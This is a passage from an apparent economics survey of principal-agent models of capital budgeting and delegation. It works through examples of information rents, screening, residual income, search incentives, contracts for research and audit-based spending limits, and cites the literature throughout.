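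A principal may also be able to choose a suitable agent instead of using payments to influence one. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) shows that if payments would make an agent choose each option with certain overall frequencies, the principal can get the same frequencies by selecting an agent with different beliefs. For example, a head office that wants more production lines can appoint someone who is a little too optimistic about them, although the model doesn't cover whether that person would accept the job. If payments can be negative, the principal can also use them to get the frequencies that an agent with different beliefs would produce. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) finds that if the principal and the agent differ only in how confident they are, the best contract uses no payments. When they also disagree in other ways and payments are useful, the payments reduce the agent's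 average bias, while the agent's beliefs determine how the remaining bias varies with what the agent learns.

### Selling the agent the return

If both sides can verify the realised return, the principal can sell it to the agent for a fixed fee $F$. The agent then gets $v_i + u_i - F$ and chooses the project with the highest combined payoff, so the principal doesn't need to ask for estimates. In the running example, the manager compares 1.2 from the line with 1.1 from the warehouse and builds the line.

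A fully informed principal who could charge the agent would also choose the project with the highest combined payoff, because it could raise the fee by whatever the agent gains. When money can move in both directions, the first best is therefore the highest combined payoff, and the principal can take all of it except the value of the agent's outside option. In the uniform example with an outside option of zero, the fee is 37/30.

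The arrangement places all of the risk on the agent. A manager who dislikes risk won't pay the full expected value, and the company may do better by selling only a share $s$ of the return. In the uniform example, the manager then chooses the project with the highest $s v_i + u_i$, whose average return to the company and the manager together is

$$\frac12 + \frac{s}{6} - \frac{s^2}{20}.$$

Selling half of the return achieves 61% of the improvement in returns that selling all of it would achieve.

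A more common obstacle is that managers can't afford to buy their divisions' returns, so under limited liability the company has to give the share away or pay a bonus for good results. In the uniform example, no schedule of bonuses is worth its cost, even though the company can measure returns perfectly. Suppose the company pays a small bonus $w$ for choosing a project that returns $v$. The manager would have chosen this project half the time anyway, so the bonus costs about $w/2$. It raises the probability that the manager chooses the project by $w$, and each extra time the company gains $v - 1/2$ on average, which is at most 1/2, so the gain never exceeds $w/2$. Larger bonuses do no better, because each further increase changes fewer decisions.

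This result depends on the manager's private stakes being as large as the company's. If the manager's own payoffs range only from 0 to 0.1, giving the manager 10% of the return raises the company's payoff from 0.5 to 0.555. Paying for results therefore suits decisions in which managers' tastes are strong enough to matter but small compared with the company's stakes.

The agent also has to sign before it learns what the projects are worth, because a manager who already knows that the best available project has a combined payoff of 0.8 will refuse to pay 1.233 for it. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge*, describes such a situation, in which all agents look identical to the principal when the contract is signed and each learns something private only later.

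### The information rent

Suppose a standard project is worth 0.4 to head office after all costs. A new project is worth 1, but carrying it out costs the manager an amount $c$ that only the manager knows. Head office considers every cost between 0 and 1 equally likely.

The new project creates more value when $1 - c > 0.4$, so the first best is to carry it out whenever the cost is below 0.6. Compared with always doing the standard project, this brings an average gain of

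$$\int_0^{0.6} (0.6 - c)\,dc = 0.18.$$

Head office offers a price $p$ for the new project, and the manager accepts if $c < p$, which has probability $p$. Each acceptance brings head office $1 - p$ instead of 0.4, so its average gain is $p(0.6 - p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.3$.

| Price | Gain to head office | Gain to manager | Lost to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
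| 0.45 | 0.068 | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.180 | 0 |

At a price of 0.3, a manager with a cost of 0.1 keeps 0.2. The average of these surpluses, 0.045, is the information rent. A manager with a cost of 0.45 turns the offer down even though the new project would create 0.15 more value than the standard one. Head office could avoid that by offering 0.6, but it would then pay 0.6 to managers who would have accepted much less, and the rent would equal the entire gain.

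A more elaborate contract doesn't help. Let $q(c)$ be the probability that the new project goes ahead when the manager reports a cost of $c$, and $R(c)$ the manager's rent. By claiming a slightly higher cost $c + dc$, the manager would get $R(c+dc) + q(c+dc)\,dc$, because it would receive compensation for a cost it doesn't have. To keep the manager honest, head office must let the rent rise at the rate $q$ as the cost falls, so that

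$$R(c) = \int_c^1 q(z)\,dz.$$

The average rent is therefore at least $\int_0^1 c\,q(c)\,dc$. Subtracting it from the total gain leaves head office with

$$\int_0^1 q(c)\,(0.6 - 2c)\,dc.$$

Head office maximises this by setting $q = 1$ when $c < 0.3$ and $q = 0$ otherwise, which a price of 0.3 achieves. In effect, head office counts the manager's cost twice, once as the cost itself and once as the extra rent that goes to every manager with a lower cost.

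If the manager signs before learning the cost, head office can offer 0.6 for the new project and charge 0.18 for the contract. The manager then takes the new project whenever its cost is below 0.6 and earns back the 0.18 on average. Head office keeps 0.4 whichever project goes ahead, plus the 0.18 fee, so it gets the whole gain. But a manager whose cost turns out to be 0.8 loses the fee, and the scheme fails if managers can reclaim the fee and leave after learning that their cost is high.

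Rents can be larger when the manager could use the information elsewhere. *Capital budgeting and managerial compensation* (Dutta, 2003) studies a manager whose skills are essential to a project and who could pursue it as an independent venture. The manager is harder for the owner to retain when the project has better prospects outside the firm.

The party with the private cost may also be an outside supplier that head office never communicates with. In Thereze and Vaidya's *Delegated Contracting* (2026), a division knows how much the organisation would benefit from a purchase and the supplier knows its own cost, but the division is willing to spend more than the organisation would like. The organisation can only restrict which contracts the division may offer. Its best policy is to allow any contracts that keep expected spending below a cap. Under additional assumptions about the supplier's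 cost, the organisation need only publish a maximum price for each quantity.

The organisation would sometimes do better if it could deal with the supplier directly. The division's offer can reveal what the division knows, so the supplier must be willing to accept and to choose honestly whatever that information is. If the organisation negotiated with the supplier itself, it could keep the division's information private. Honesty would then have to be worthwhile for the supplier only on average across the things the division might know.

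### Why several private payoffs are harder

With one private cost, head office can rank all possible managers from lowest to highest cost. Each is tempted to pose as a manager with a slightly higher cost, and the rents add up along the ranking. With two private costs, managers differ in two dimensions and can exaggerate either cost or both. Which lie is most tempting depends on the contract that head office is trying to design. Economists call this problem multidimensional screening.

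The best contract can then include options that nobody would want under full information. Suppose head office can choose between two new projects, each worth 1, and gets 0 if neither goes ahead. The manager is equally likely to be one of three types:

| Type of manager | Cost of project 1 | Cost of project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in project 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Specialist in project 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
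| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If head office offers 0.2 for either project, only the specialists accept, and head office gets 0.8 two thirds of the time, or 0.533 on average. If it offers 0.6, everyone accepts, but it gets only 0.4. No other price list gives it a higher average than the 0.2 offer.

Head office can add a third option that pays a manager 0.6 for doing whichever project a coin flip selects. The generalist accepts. A specialist would face an average cost of 0.6 and gain nothing by switching, so head office can still pay specialists only 0.2. Its expected payoff is now 0.667, the same as if it knew the manager's type. The coin flip works because it is costly only to managers with a strong preference. In the previous example, with its single uniformly distributed cost, there was no such preference, and a plain price was enough.

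Jeon's *Relying on the Agent in Charge of Production for Project Evaluation* models a choice between a safe project with a fixed revenue and a risky one. The agent privately knows what each would cost to produce and has a private signal about the risky project's profitability. If a signal in favour of the risky project is also good news for the agent, the principal loses nothing by relying on the agent to evaluate the projects. If it is bad news for the agent, the agent has conflicting incentives to lie, and the best contract may favour either project. Jeon takes this as a reason to separate long-term strategic decisions from day-to-day operations.

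### Paying for a better proposal

The examples so far assume that head office knows which projects exist. In their 2008 draft, Armstrong and Vickers studied the opposite case, in which the agent can hide projects, and ruled out payments as impossible or not credible. One reason they gave is that managers usually have several tasks, and paying for one may lead them to neglect the others. Their 2010 article adds a principal who can pay the agent to choose a desirable project.

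*Screening for breakthroughs* (2020) generalises their finding that paying the agent can be a mistake. A payment moves value from principal to agent one for one, so it is useful only where giving the agent the same benefit through the choice of project would reduce the principal's payoff by more. This happens where the frontier, which shows the principal's highest possible payoff for each payoff to the agent, has a slope steeper than −1.

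In the running example, switching from the line to the warehouse gives the manager 0.4 and costs the company 0.5, so paying the manager 0.4 to propose the line is cheaper. If the manager values the warehouse at 0.9 instead of 0.7, head office would have to pay 0.6 to gain 0.5, so it shouldn't pay. The same work finds that a principal should never pay before the agent discloses the better option, and head office pays nothing for the warehouse here.

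Random approval may be better for the company than paying, even when paying is better than giving way. Suppose the manager always has the warehouse, worth 0.7 to the manager, and has the line with probability $\pi$. Paying the manager 0.4 for proposing the line gives the company $0.4 + 0.1\pi$ on average. Approving the warehouse with probability 3/7 also makes the manager willing to propose the line, and gives the company about $0.17 + 0.73\pi$. Payment is better than random approval only if the manager has the line less than 36% of the time. In this example, being able to pay adds at most about 0.03 to what the company gets under the best rule without money.

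Payments become more useful when the manager has many projects to choose from. In the earlier example with an average of $\mu$ projects, suppose the company pays a small premium $t$ for a project that is perfect for the company but that the manager barely likes. The premium costs the company $t$ whenever the manager would have proposed the project anyway. It changes the proposal if the manager prefers another permitted project by less than $t$. This happens with probability of about $\mu t/2$, and the company then gains 1/2 on average. The premium is therefore worthwhile only if $\mu$ is above 4, and a premium on any other kind of project is even harder to justify.

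### Choosing among several managers' projects

Companies often choose among projects that belong to different managers, each of whom wants funding. Bar and Gordon (2014), in *Optimal Project Selection Mechanisms*, study a principal who can select up to $m$ of $n$ projects and uses payments, under limited liability, to learn their quality. The best mechanism scores projects on what the principal can observe and what the managers report. But if every reported quality exceeds a threshold specific to that project, the principal selects projects using only what it can observe.

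Honest reports cost money, and a simple case shows why the principal may stop buying them. Suppose a manager's project returns an amount between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the manager enjoys 0.1 if head office selects it. The alternative is worth a known amount $k$. To make the manager admit to a low return, head office must pay 0.1 whenever it rejects the project. It therefore gets $v$ if it selects the project and $k - 0.1$ if it doesn't, and by choosing the larger it expects

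$$\frac{1 + (k - 0.1)^2}{2}.$$

If $k = 0.5$, this is 0.58, so asking is worthwhile. If $k \approx 0.65$, this equals $k$, so head office does just as well by taking the alternative without asking.

Bar and Gordon relate each threshold both to this break-even point and to the value of selecting one project from an endless supply of identical ones. In the simple case, the two are equal. A head office with an endless supply can pay 0.1 to reject a project and start again, so the value of starting again must satisfy the same equation as $k$.

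A company can use an approval rule that makes lying less rewarding, instead of paying for honest reports. Berkovitch and Israel (2004), in *Why the NPV Criterion Does not Maximize NPV*, consider managers who want to build empires and must choose among mutually exclusive projects. Net present value, or NPV, is the present value of a project's returns minus its cost. The profitability index divides the present value of the returns by the cost, and the internal rate of return is the discount rate at which NPV is zero. Berkovitch and Israel find that a company that wants to maximise NPV may do better by selecting projects with the index or the rate of return, which both tend to penalise projects that need a lot of capital.

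For instance, suppose a small project costs \$10 million and returns \$14 million in present value, while a large one costs \$100 million and returns \$102 million. The small project has the higher NPV, \$4 million against \$2 million, but a manager who prefers the large one can reverse this ranking by overstating its returns by 3%. The profitability index is 1.4 for the small project and 1.02 for the large one, so to reverse that ranking the manager would have to overstate the large project's returns by more than 37%.

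The index can also lead to the wrong choice. If the large project really returned \$120 million, its NPV would be \$20 million, but the index would still favour the small one. Its advantage therefore depends on exaggeration being common and excellent large projects being rare. Nocke and Whinston's tougher standard for large mergers corrects a similar bias towards size.

### Pay packages that reveal a project's quality

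If head office can measure returns, it can tie the size of a manager's budget to the form of the manager's pay. Suppose a good project returns \$2 million and a poor one \$1 million, and the manager privately values a larger budget at \$100,000. Head office offers a choice between a small budget with a salary of \$250,000 and a large budget with no salary but 10% of the return. For a manager with a good project, the second package is worth \$300,000, so the manager takes it. With a poor project, it is worth only \$200,000, so the manager takes the salary.

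Bernardo, Cai and Luo (2001), in *Capital budgeting and compensation with asymmetric information and moral hazard*, study managers who can misstate a project's quality and would rather avoid effort. In the optimal mechanism, managers of better projects get more performance pay and lower fixed wages, which discourages managers of poor projects from overstating their quality. The company always invests less than it would under the NPV rule. Similarly, at the price of 0.3 in the worked example, head office gave up some worthwhile projects to reduce the rent.

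Their result also makes the evidence on executive pay harder to interpret. If divisions with more performance pay have better results, the company may have given those managers more performance pay because their projects were better to begin with, so the correlation doesn't show that the pay caused the results.

*Capital Budgeting in Multidivision Firms* (Bernardo and colleagues, 2004) finds the same pattern of pay in a firm with two divisions, which again generally invests too little. García studies principals who set pay along with budgets or task assignments, and shows that private information makes incentives and investment substitutes for the principal. But in Harris and Raviv's models from the 1990s, managers like investing for its own sake, and the best capital budgeting rule can lead to too much investment or too little.

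### Residual income

A manager who can't buy a division's return can still pay for the capital the division uses. Residual income is a year's cash flow minus depreciation and minus an interest charge on the investment's remaining book value. A bonus based on residual income resembles selling the manager the return in instalments, because the manager shares in whatever the investment earns above its cost of capital.

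The present value of an investment's residual income over its whole life equals its NPV, however the company spreads the depreciation. The timing still matters to a manager who is impatient or expects to leave. Take an investment that costs 100 and brings in 45 after one year and 90 after two, with a cost of capital of 10%. Its NPV is 15.3. If the company depreciates it by 50 a year, the first year shows a loss, and a manager who plans to leave after that year won't invest.

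| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 45.0 | 90.0 | 115.3 |
| Residual income, equal depreciation | −15.0 | 35.0 | 15.3 |
| Residual income, charges matched to benefits | 6.0 | 11.9 | 15.3 |

The last row uses the solution of Rogerson (1997), in *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Managerial Investment Incentives*. Suppose an investment costs $I$ and brings in $\theta x_t$ in year $t$. Head office knows the pattern $x_t$ but only the manager knows the scale $\theta$. With a cost of capital of $r$, head office sets each year's depreciation so that depreciation and interest together come to

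$$\frac{x_t I}{X}, \qquad X = \sum_s \frac{x_s}{(1+r)^s}.$$

Residual income in year $t$ is $x_t(\theta - I/X)$, which equals $x_t/X$ times the NPV, so it has the same sign as the NPV in every year the investment brings in money. Any manager with a positive share of residual income therefore wants to invest exactly when the NPV is positive, however impatient the manager is. In the example, this method depreciates 29 in the first year and 71 in the second. Reichelstein (1997), in *Investment Decisions and Managerial Performance Evaluation*, argues that among simple linear measures based on a company's accounts, only residual income gives managers this incentive regardless of their patience.

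The method works less well for choosing between projects than for deciding whether to accept a single one. Suppose an alternative project also costs 100 and brings in 121 after one year and nothing afterwards. Its NPV is 10, lower than the first project's 15.3, but its residual income in the first year is 11 instead of 6. A manager who expects to leave after a year will choose it. Both projects correctly pass the test, but their annual residual income depends on how early they pay as well as on how much they are worth.

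Rogerson's and Reichelstein's results also leave out much of the conflict of interest. If the manager prefers the warehouse for its extra staff, a small share of residual income won't change the manager's mind. An interest charge equal to the company's cost of capital leads to efficient investment, but it doesn't necessarily maximise what the company keeps. If managers can pad their cost estimates and keep the difference, as in the example with the new project, the company does better with a higher charge, so it has another reason to set its hurdle rate above its cost of capital.

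## Contracts when the agent must find projects or carry them out

So far the agent has had its projects from the start and only had to choose among them. But a manager who wants a new warehouse must look for sites, and somebody has to make the project work once head office approves it. Head office can't observe the effort that goes into these tasks, and a rule that improves the manager's choice of project may discourage the manager from making any effort.

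### Searching for a project

Armstrong and Vickers also study an agent who has to search. If neither side is impatient, their model works as follows. The agent pays a cost $C$ to draw a project at random, and can draw as often as it likes. The principal permits a project if $v \ge r(u)$, as before. The agent stops at the first permitted project that gives it at least $U$, which is what it expects from searching afresh, after search costs. One more draw must then be worth exactly what it costs:

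$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(u-U,\,0)\,\mathbf{1}\{v \ge r(u)\}\big].$$

Let $Z$ be the average value to the principal of the project that ends the search. A stricter rule can raise $Z$ but lowers $U$, and an agent with a negative $U$ won't search at all. Let $\gamma$ be the weight that the principal should put on the agent's payoff to keep it searching. When the agent finds a project $(u,v)$, approving it is worth $v + \gamma u$ to the principal on this reckoning. Refusing it sends the agent back to search, which is worth $Z + \gamma U$. The principal should approve if the first amount is at least as large as the second, so the threshold is

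$$r(u) = Z - \gamma(u - U).$$

This is a straight line whatever distribution the projects come from. It slopes down, so a project that the agent likes more has to meet a lower standard. When the agent already had its projects and the principal cared only about $v$, the best threshold sloped up.

Take the earlier uniform example, with $u$ between 0 and 1, $v$ between −1 and 1, and $\alpha = 0$, so that the company cares only about $v$. It then leaves the manager with $U = 0$, just enough to make searching worthwhile. Since $Z$ must equal the average $v$ of permitted projects, $1 - Z = \gamma/\sqrt3$. The condition for the manager to search becomes

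$$C = \frac{1-Z}{4} + \frac{\gamma}{6}.$$

Together these give $Z \approx 1 - 1.86C$ and $\gamma \approx 3.22C$. If each draw costs the manager 0.3, the rule is

$$r(u) \approx 0.44 - 0.96u,$$

which falls from 0.44 at $u = 0$ to −0.52 at $u = 1$. Head office refuses a project worth 0.1 to the manager and 0.3 to the company, but approves one worth 0.9 to the manager that costs the company 0.3. About 14% of the projects it permits would harm the company.

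Head office has to permit some harmful projects here. If it permitted only projects that benefit the company, half of all draws would qualify, and the manager would gain an average of 0.5 from each. A draw would then be worth 0.25 to the manager but cost 0.3, so the manager wouldn't search and the company would get nothing. Under the best rule, the company gets 0.44.

| Cost of a draw | Company's payoff, also the threshold at $u=0$ | Threshold at $u=1$ | Payoff from the best single cutoff |
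|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.981 | 0.949 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.493 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | −0.014 | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.443 | −0.522 | 0.400 |

The last column shows what the company gets if it applies the same cutoff whatever the manager's payoff. At a cost of 0.3, that cutoff is −0.2. The sloping rule does better because approving a project the manager loves encourages more search than approving one the manager barely likes, for the same loss to the company. The advantage is small when search costs little, so a company that can't measure its managers' tastes again loses little by using a single hurdle rate.

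The same reasoning applies to a competition authority if firms have to look for merger partners. Suppose the authority wants to maximise total welfare, counting search costs, and each draw costs 0.1. In the uniform example, the threshold then has a slope of −0.87, close to the slope of −1 in a total-welfare test. The authority should require a merger to raise total welfare by between 0.92 and 1.02, depending on its profitability. This rule is far stricter than approving any merger that raises total welfare, but it also differs from the consumer test that did well when firms already had several mergers to choose from. The authority therefore needs to know whether finding the alternatives took effort, as well as how many there were.

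Impatience makes the contrast with the earlier rule sharper. Suppose both sides are so impatient that the manager takes the first permitted project, and that the cost of search effort rises with its square. The manager then finds projects at a speed proportional to $B$, the average payoff the manager gets from a draw, counting forbidden projects as zero. If the company gets $A$ from a draw on average, its payoff is proportional to $AB$. Permitting one more kind of project adds $v$ to $A$ and $u$ to $B$, in proportion to how often that kind turns up, so it helps when $vB + uA$ is positive. The best threshold is therefore

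$$r(u) = -\frac{A}{B}\,u.$$

Head office permits everything that benefits the company and some projects that don't. In the uniform example, $A/B$ is 0.62. Compared with permitting only beneficial projects, this rule makes the manager search 41% faster and raises the company's payoff by 23%.

Both versions require an unusual commitment from the head office, which must promise to approve harmful projects. Once the manager has searched, the head office may be tempted to refuse them, and a manager who expects this won't search.

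### Discretion as a reason to investigate

The agent may also need to investigate projects that both sides already know exist. Aghion and Tirole assume that each side can spend effort to learn the payoffs. If the principal keeps the formal right to decide and learns the payoffs, it overrules the agent. The agent's investigation is then wasted, so an agent who expects the principal to be well informed may learn little.

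In the earlier case, the company's good project is worth 10 to it and has a 60% chance of also being the manager's favourite. Let $\lambda$ be this chance, $h$ the chance that head office learns the payoffs without the manager's help, and $u$ what the manager gets from the favourite. For simplicity, we assume that the manager either investigates, which always reveals the payoffs, or does nothing.

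If head office keeps control, investigating helps the manager only when head office is uninformed, so the gain is $(1-h)u$. If head office delegates, an informed manager always gets the favourite, worth $u$. A manager who hasn't investigated follows head office's suggestion if it has one, and gets $\lambda h u$ on average. The gain from investigating is then $(1-\lambda h)u$, which is larger than when head office keeps control. Suppose an investigation costs the manager $0.7u$.

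| Head office's own chance of learning the payoffs | Company's payoff if head office keeps control | Company's payoff if it delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

At 0.4, if head office keeps control, the manager no longer investigates, because the expected gain of $0.6u$ is below the cost. Delegating restores the incentive and raises the company's payoff from 4 to 6. But head office would do even better by keeping control and knowing less. A promise not to interfere would not work, since an informed head office would want to break it.

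The case for delegation depends on how strongly effort responds to it. Suppose instead that the manager chooses a probability of learning the payoffs, at a cost that rises with the square of that probability. Keeping control is then better for the company for any given $h$ between 0 and 1. Delegation still increases the manager's effort, but not by enough to make up for the decisions the company loses.

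A head office can also limit its own interference by taking on too much work. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded, since superiors with many subordinates investigate each proposal less. They find another reason for high hurdle rates. A project under central control takes up executives' attention, which its accounts don't show as a cost, so it should face a higher hurdle rate than a delegated one.

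Central control can also discourage communication. Suppose a manager has information that would help head office investigate. Under central control, the manager expects $\lambda u$ if head office becomes informed. If it doesn't, the manager expects $u$ times their own probability of becoming informed. A manager whose probability exceeds $\lambda$ therefore withholds the information. A manager with the right to decide can safely share it, because head office can only make suggestions.

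Restricting choice can sometimes encourage investigation too. Armstrong and Vickers point to a model by Szalay in which principal and agent want the same outcome but the agent must make the effort to learn what it is. Suppose the right budget is either nothing or \$1 million, with equal probability, and both sides' losses equal the square of the error in millions. A manager who doesn't investigate would spend half a million and lose 0.25. If head office bans intermediate budgets, an uninformed manager loses 0.5 on average, so investigating becomes worth twice as much. A manager who investigates loses nothing from the ban, because the right budget is never in between. If it sometimes were, head office would have to weigh the loss from banning it against the benefit of the extra effort.

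### Choosing a project and then carrying it out

The agent's effort may come after the project is chosen. In *Delegation and incentives*, Bester and Krähmer (2008) extend the standard model of paying for unobserved effort by having either the principal or the agent select the project before the agent works. The agent's effort depends on the pay and on which project was selected. Bester and Krähmer find that concern about effort makes the principal less willing to delegate the selection, and that delegation is never optimal under limited liability.

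A version of the running example shows how this works. Let the payoffs now arrive only if the project succeeds, so that a successful production line gives the company 0.9 and the manager 0.3, while a successful warehouse gives them 0.4 and 0.7. The manager chooses the probability of success $e$, at a personal cost of $e^2/2$, and may receive a bonus $w$ for success. The best choice of effort is $e = u_i + w$, as long as this is no more than 1, and the company expects

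$$(u_i + w)(v_i - w).$$

For the line, the best bonus is 0.3. The manager already cares so much about the warehouse that no bonus is worthwhile there.

| Who selects, and the bonus | Project | Chance of success | Company | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office, 0.3 for success | Line | 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.180 |
| Manager, no bonus | Warehouse | 0.7 | 0.280 | 0.245 |
| Manager, 0.4 for success with the line only | Line | 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.245 |

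If the manager selects the project, the same bonus has to influence both the choice and the manager's effort. It has to be 0.4 to make the manager willing to build the line, which is more than the 0.3 that is best for effort. A bonus that applied equally to both projects would never change the selection, because the manager would still get more from the warehouse.

Head office doesn't need to delegate to take account of the manager's enthusiasm either. If a successful line were worth only 0.7 to the company, the best bonus for it would be 0.2 and the company would get 0.25. Head office would then itself choose the warehouse, which would give the company 0.28. A successful warehouse is worth less than a successful line, but the manager would work harder on it.

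The general argument against delegation is that, under the same pay contract, head office could select any project the manager would, and the manager would work just as hard on it. Keeping control therefore gives the company at least as much as delegating, provided that the manager still signs. A manager who expects head office to pick an unpleasant project may demand higher pay before signing, and then delegation can save money. But if the manager can't be made to pay, can always do nothing and has no better outside offer, signing can't make the manager worse off, so delegation saves nothing.

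This argument assumes that head office knows which project the manager would choose. If only the manager knows the projects' payoffs, head office can't copy that choice, and the value of the manager's information may outweigh the loss of control. Bester and Krähmer's result is therefore a reason not to delegate merely to motivate someone, but it doesn't settle whether to delegate to an agent with better information.

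Kräkel finds that a principal might forgo delegation even when delegation would be efficient. In the example, suppose a successful line is worth 0.8 to the company. Head office still prefers to select the line, with a bonus of 0.25, because it gets 0.30 rather than the 0.28 from the warehouse. The combined payoff is only 0.45, compared with 0.53 if the manager builds the warehouse. The manager would pay for the right to choose, but limited liability prevents this.

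One person may gather the information while another carries out the project. Choe and Park (2010), in *Information, Authority, and Corporate Hierarchies*, study an owner with two projects, a manager who can learn which is better, and a worker whose effort makes the chosen project more likely to succeed. If contracts can depend only on the project's return, the owner may gain by letting the manager choose the project and set the worker's pay. The owner never gains from this delegation if contracts can also depend on the manager's report and on which project is chosen.

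The reason is that a manager paid only according to the return may prefer the same project whatever the circumstances, and may recommend it without finding anything out. A manager who also has to pay the worker keeps what is left, which depends on matching the project to the circumstances. Choe and Park find that delegation is more attractive when information is cheaper for the manager and more valuable, and when the worker's effort is more costly. Giving authority to the worker never helps. In their model, then, any authority the owner delegates goes to the manager, who gathers the information, and delegating helps only because the owner can't write a more detailed contract.

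### Paying for research without inviting exaggeration

A contract can give an agent a preference among projects when it otherwise has none. Häfner and Taylor (2018), in *Contracting for Research*, consider a principal who must decide how much to invest in a project that may be good or bad. The principal gives an agent money for research, but the agent can keep some of it and make up a report. Nobody else can check the agent's findings, which may be positive or negative, and weak or strong. The only later evidence is whether the project succeeds, and good projects sometimes fail.

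To make research worthwhile for the agent, the principal has to reward reports that the outcome supports, by paying for success after a positive report and for failure after a negative one. But a stronger positive report leads to more investment, which makes success more likely. This gives the agent a reason to exaggerate, since the bonus becomes more likely too.

Suppose a company invests modestly after a weak positive finding and heavily after a strong one. With modest investment, a good project succeeds 50% of the time and a bad one 10%. With heavy investment, the figures are 80% and 30%. An analyst has weak evidence that puts the chance that the project is good at 60%. If the bonus for success is \$100,000, an honest report earns the analyst an average of \$34,000, and claiming strong evidence earns an average of \$60,000.

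The remedy has two parts. The company raises the bonus after a weak report to \$125,000 and adds a fixed payment of \$17,500 that doesn't depend on the outcome. If $p$ is the analyst's estimate of the chance that the project is good, expected pay in thousands of dollars is now

$$17.5 + 125(0.1 + 0.4p) = 30 + 50p$$

after a weak report, and $100(0.3 + 0.5p) = 30 + 50p$ after a strong one. The analyst no longer gains by exaggerating at any $p$. As with the equalising payments in the previous section, honesty leaves the agent exactly indifferent.

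The scheme must pay for negative findings to work. Research doesn't change the average value of $p$, because the possible good and bad news balance out in advance. If the analyst could earn only $30 + 50p$, research would therefore leave average pay unchanged, and the analyst would keep the budget instead of spending it on research. A bonus for correctly predicting failure gives the analyst a reason to find out whether the evidence is good or bad.

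The company can reduce what it pays the analyst by investing somewhat less after strong findings. Suppose that good projects then succeed 70% of the time and bad ones 22%. Falsely claiming strong evidence now earns the analyst less, so with the bonus after a strong report adjusted to about \$104,000, the fixed payment for weak findings can fall from \$17,500 to about \$10,400. The analyst's expected pay after any positive finding falls by about \$7,100.

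Häfner and Taylor prove that, for both positive and negative reports, the best contract always follows the ideal level of investment up to a certain strength of evidence and treats all stronger findings the same. A small cut from the ideal investment costs the company almost nothing, since the last dollar invested only just pays for itself. The cut also applies only to rare, extreme findings, while the saving applies to the whole schedule of payments. Asking only for a yes or a no would be too crude, because the company could respond to differences among weaker findings at the same pay cost.

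They argue that when scientific journals demand stronger statistical evidence, spurious results become harder to produce, but the reward for inflating a finding also increases. They therefore recommend that institutions pay researchers something for weak results and that journals take well-supported negative results seriously. The model makes this plausible, though it has only one researcher and one employer and leaves out competition for publication.

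### Paying only for a correct report

If the principal eventually learns the truth, a simpler contract is enough. In *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025), the agent chooses how much effort to spend finding out which of several possible states is true, then names a state without saying how sure it is. The best contract pays only when the named state turns out to be true. Paying for a wrong report would reward an agent who had failed to find the truth or had concealed it, which would weaken the incentive to investigate.

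The size of the payment should depend on which state the agent correctly names. Suppose a market is good with probability 90% and bad otherwise, and that an investigation costs the analyst \$1,000 and always reveals the truth. If the company pays the same bonus for either correct answer, an analyst who doesn't investigate can say "good" and collect 90% of the time. Investigating is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least \$10,000.

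The company can instead pay \$1,111 for correctly reporting a good market and \$10,000 for correctly reporting a bad one. Guessing either way then earns the analyst \$1,000 on average. Investigating earns \$2,000 on average, or \$1,000 after the cost. This is as much as guessing earns, so the analyst is willing to investigate. The company's expected payment falls from \$10,000 to \$2,000. The \$1,000 the analyst keeps is an information rent, which limited liability prevents the company from recovering.

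Often the company sees only a noisy result, such as the value of its portfolio after it has acted on the report. Shao and Fang propose paying a large bonus if the result falls within a narrow band around what it should be if the report is correct. For some common kinds of noise, as the limit on the bonus rises, the company's payoff approaches the best it could get from any contract that keeps the agent honest. Narrow bands need large bonuses, however, because even an honest agent's result will often fall outside them by chance.

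It isn't always worth paying the agent to be honest. In an example with four equally likely states, acting on a report of state 2 is just as good for the company when the true state is 1. If investigating costs the agent 1, the company must pay at least 1.67 on average to make the agent investigate and always report truthfully. A contract under which the agent reports state 2 in both state 1 and state 2 costs 0.08 less, and the company's decisions are worth the same to it. This doesn't contradict the revelation principle, because the report here also determines what the company does. A company that could separate its decision from the report could ask for the true state and promise to treat state 1 as state 2. Shao and Fang show that if every false report reduces the company's payoff enough, the company can do at least as well with a contract that keeps the agent honest.

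## Audits and inspections

A principal who can check the agent's report at a cost can let the agent claim anything, without demanding evidence or paying for honesty. The principal must decide which claims are worth checking and what to do if the agent is caught lying.

### Spending limits and the threat of an audit

*The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) models a division that knows how productive capital would be in its hands and likes having more of it. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) summarises the best procedure as an initial spending allocation, set by head office, which the manager can increase under the threat of an audit.

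A simple version has two equally likely cases. If capital is productive, the ideal budget is \$5 million, and otherwise it is \$1 million. Only the manager knows which case holds, and the manager wants as much capital as possible. A budget that is \$1 million off costs the company \$10,000, and the loss grows with the square of the gap. An audit costs \$90,000 and reveals which case holds. A manager caught exaggerating gets no capital.

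Without audits, every manager would ask for \$5 million, so head office does best by giving everyone \$3 million, at an average loss of \$40,000. If it gives each division its ideal budget and audits every request for \$5 million, the loss is \$45,000. Auditing 80% of these requests is enough to deter exaggeration, because an exaggerating manager then gets \$5 million only one time in five, which is no better than \$1 million for certain. This reduces the loss to \$36,000.

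Head office can reduce the loss to \$30,000 with the following rule:

- Any division can spend \$2 million without questions.
- If a division asks for more, head office audits it half the time and gives it \$5 million if the audit confirms the request.
- If head office doesn't audit the request, it gives the division \$4 million.

A manager who exaggerates now gets \$4 million half the time, which is again no better than taking the \$2 million. The unproductive division has \$1 million too much, and the productive one has \$1 million too little unless head office audits it. Harris and Raviv find the same pattern of overinvestment when capital is unproductive and underinvestment when it is productive. Head office accepts these errors because small ones cost little and both kinds make exaggerating less tempting, which reduces the need for expensive audits.

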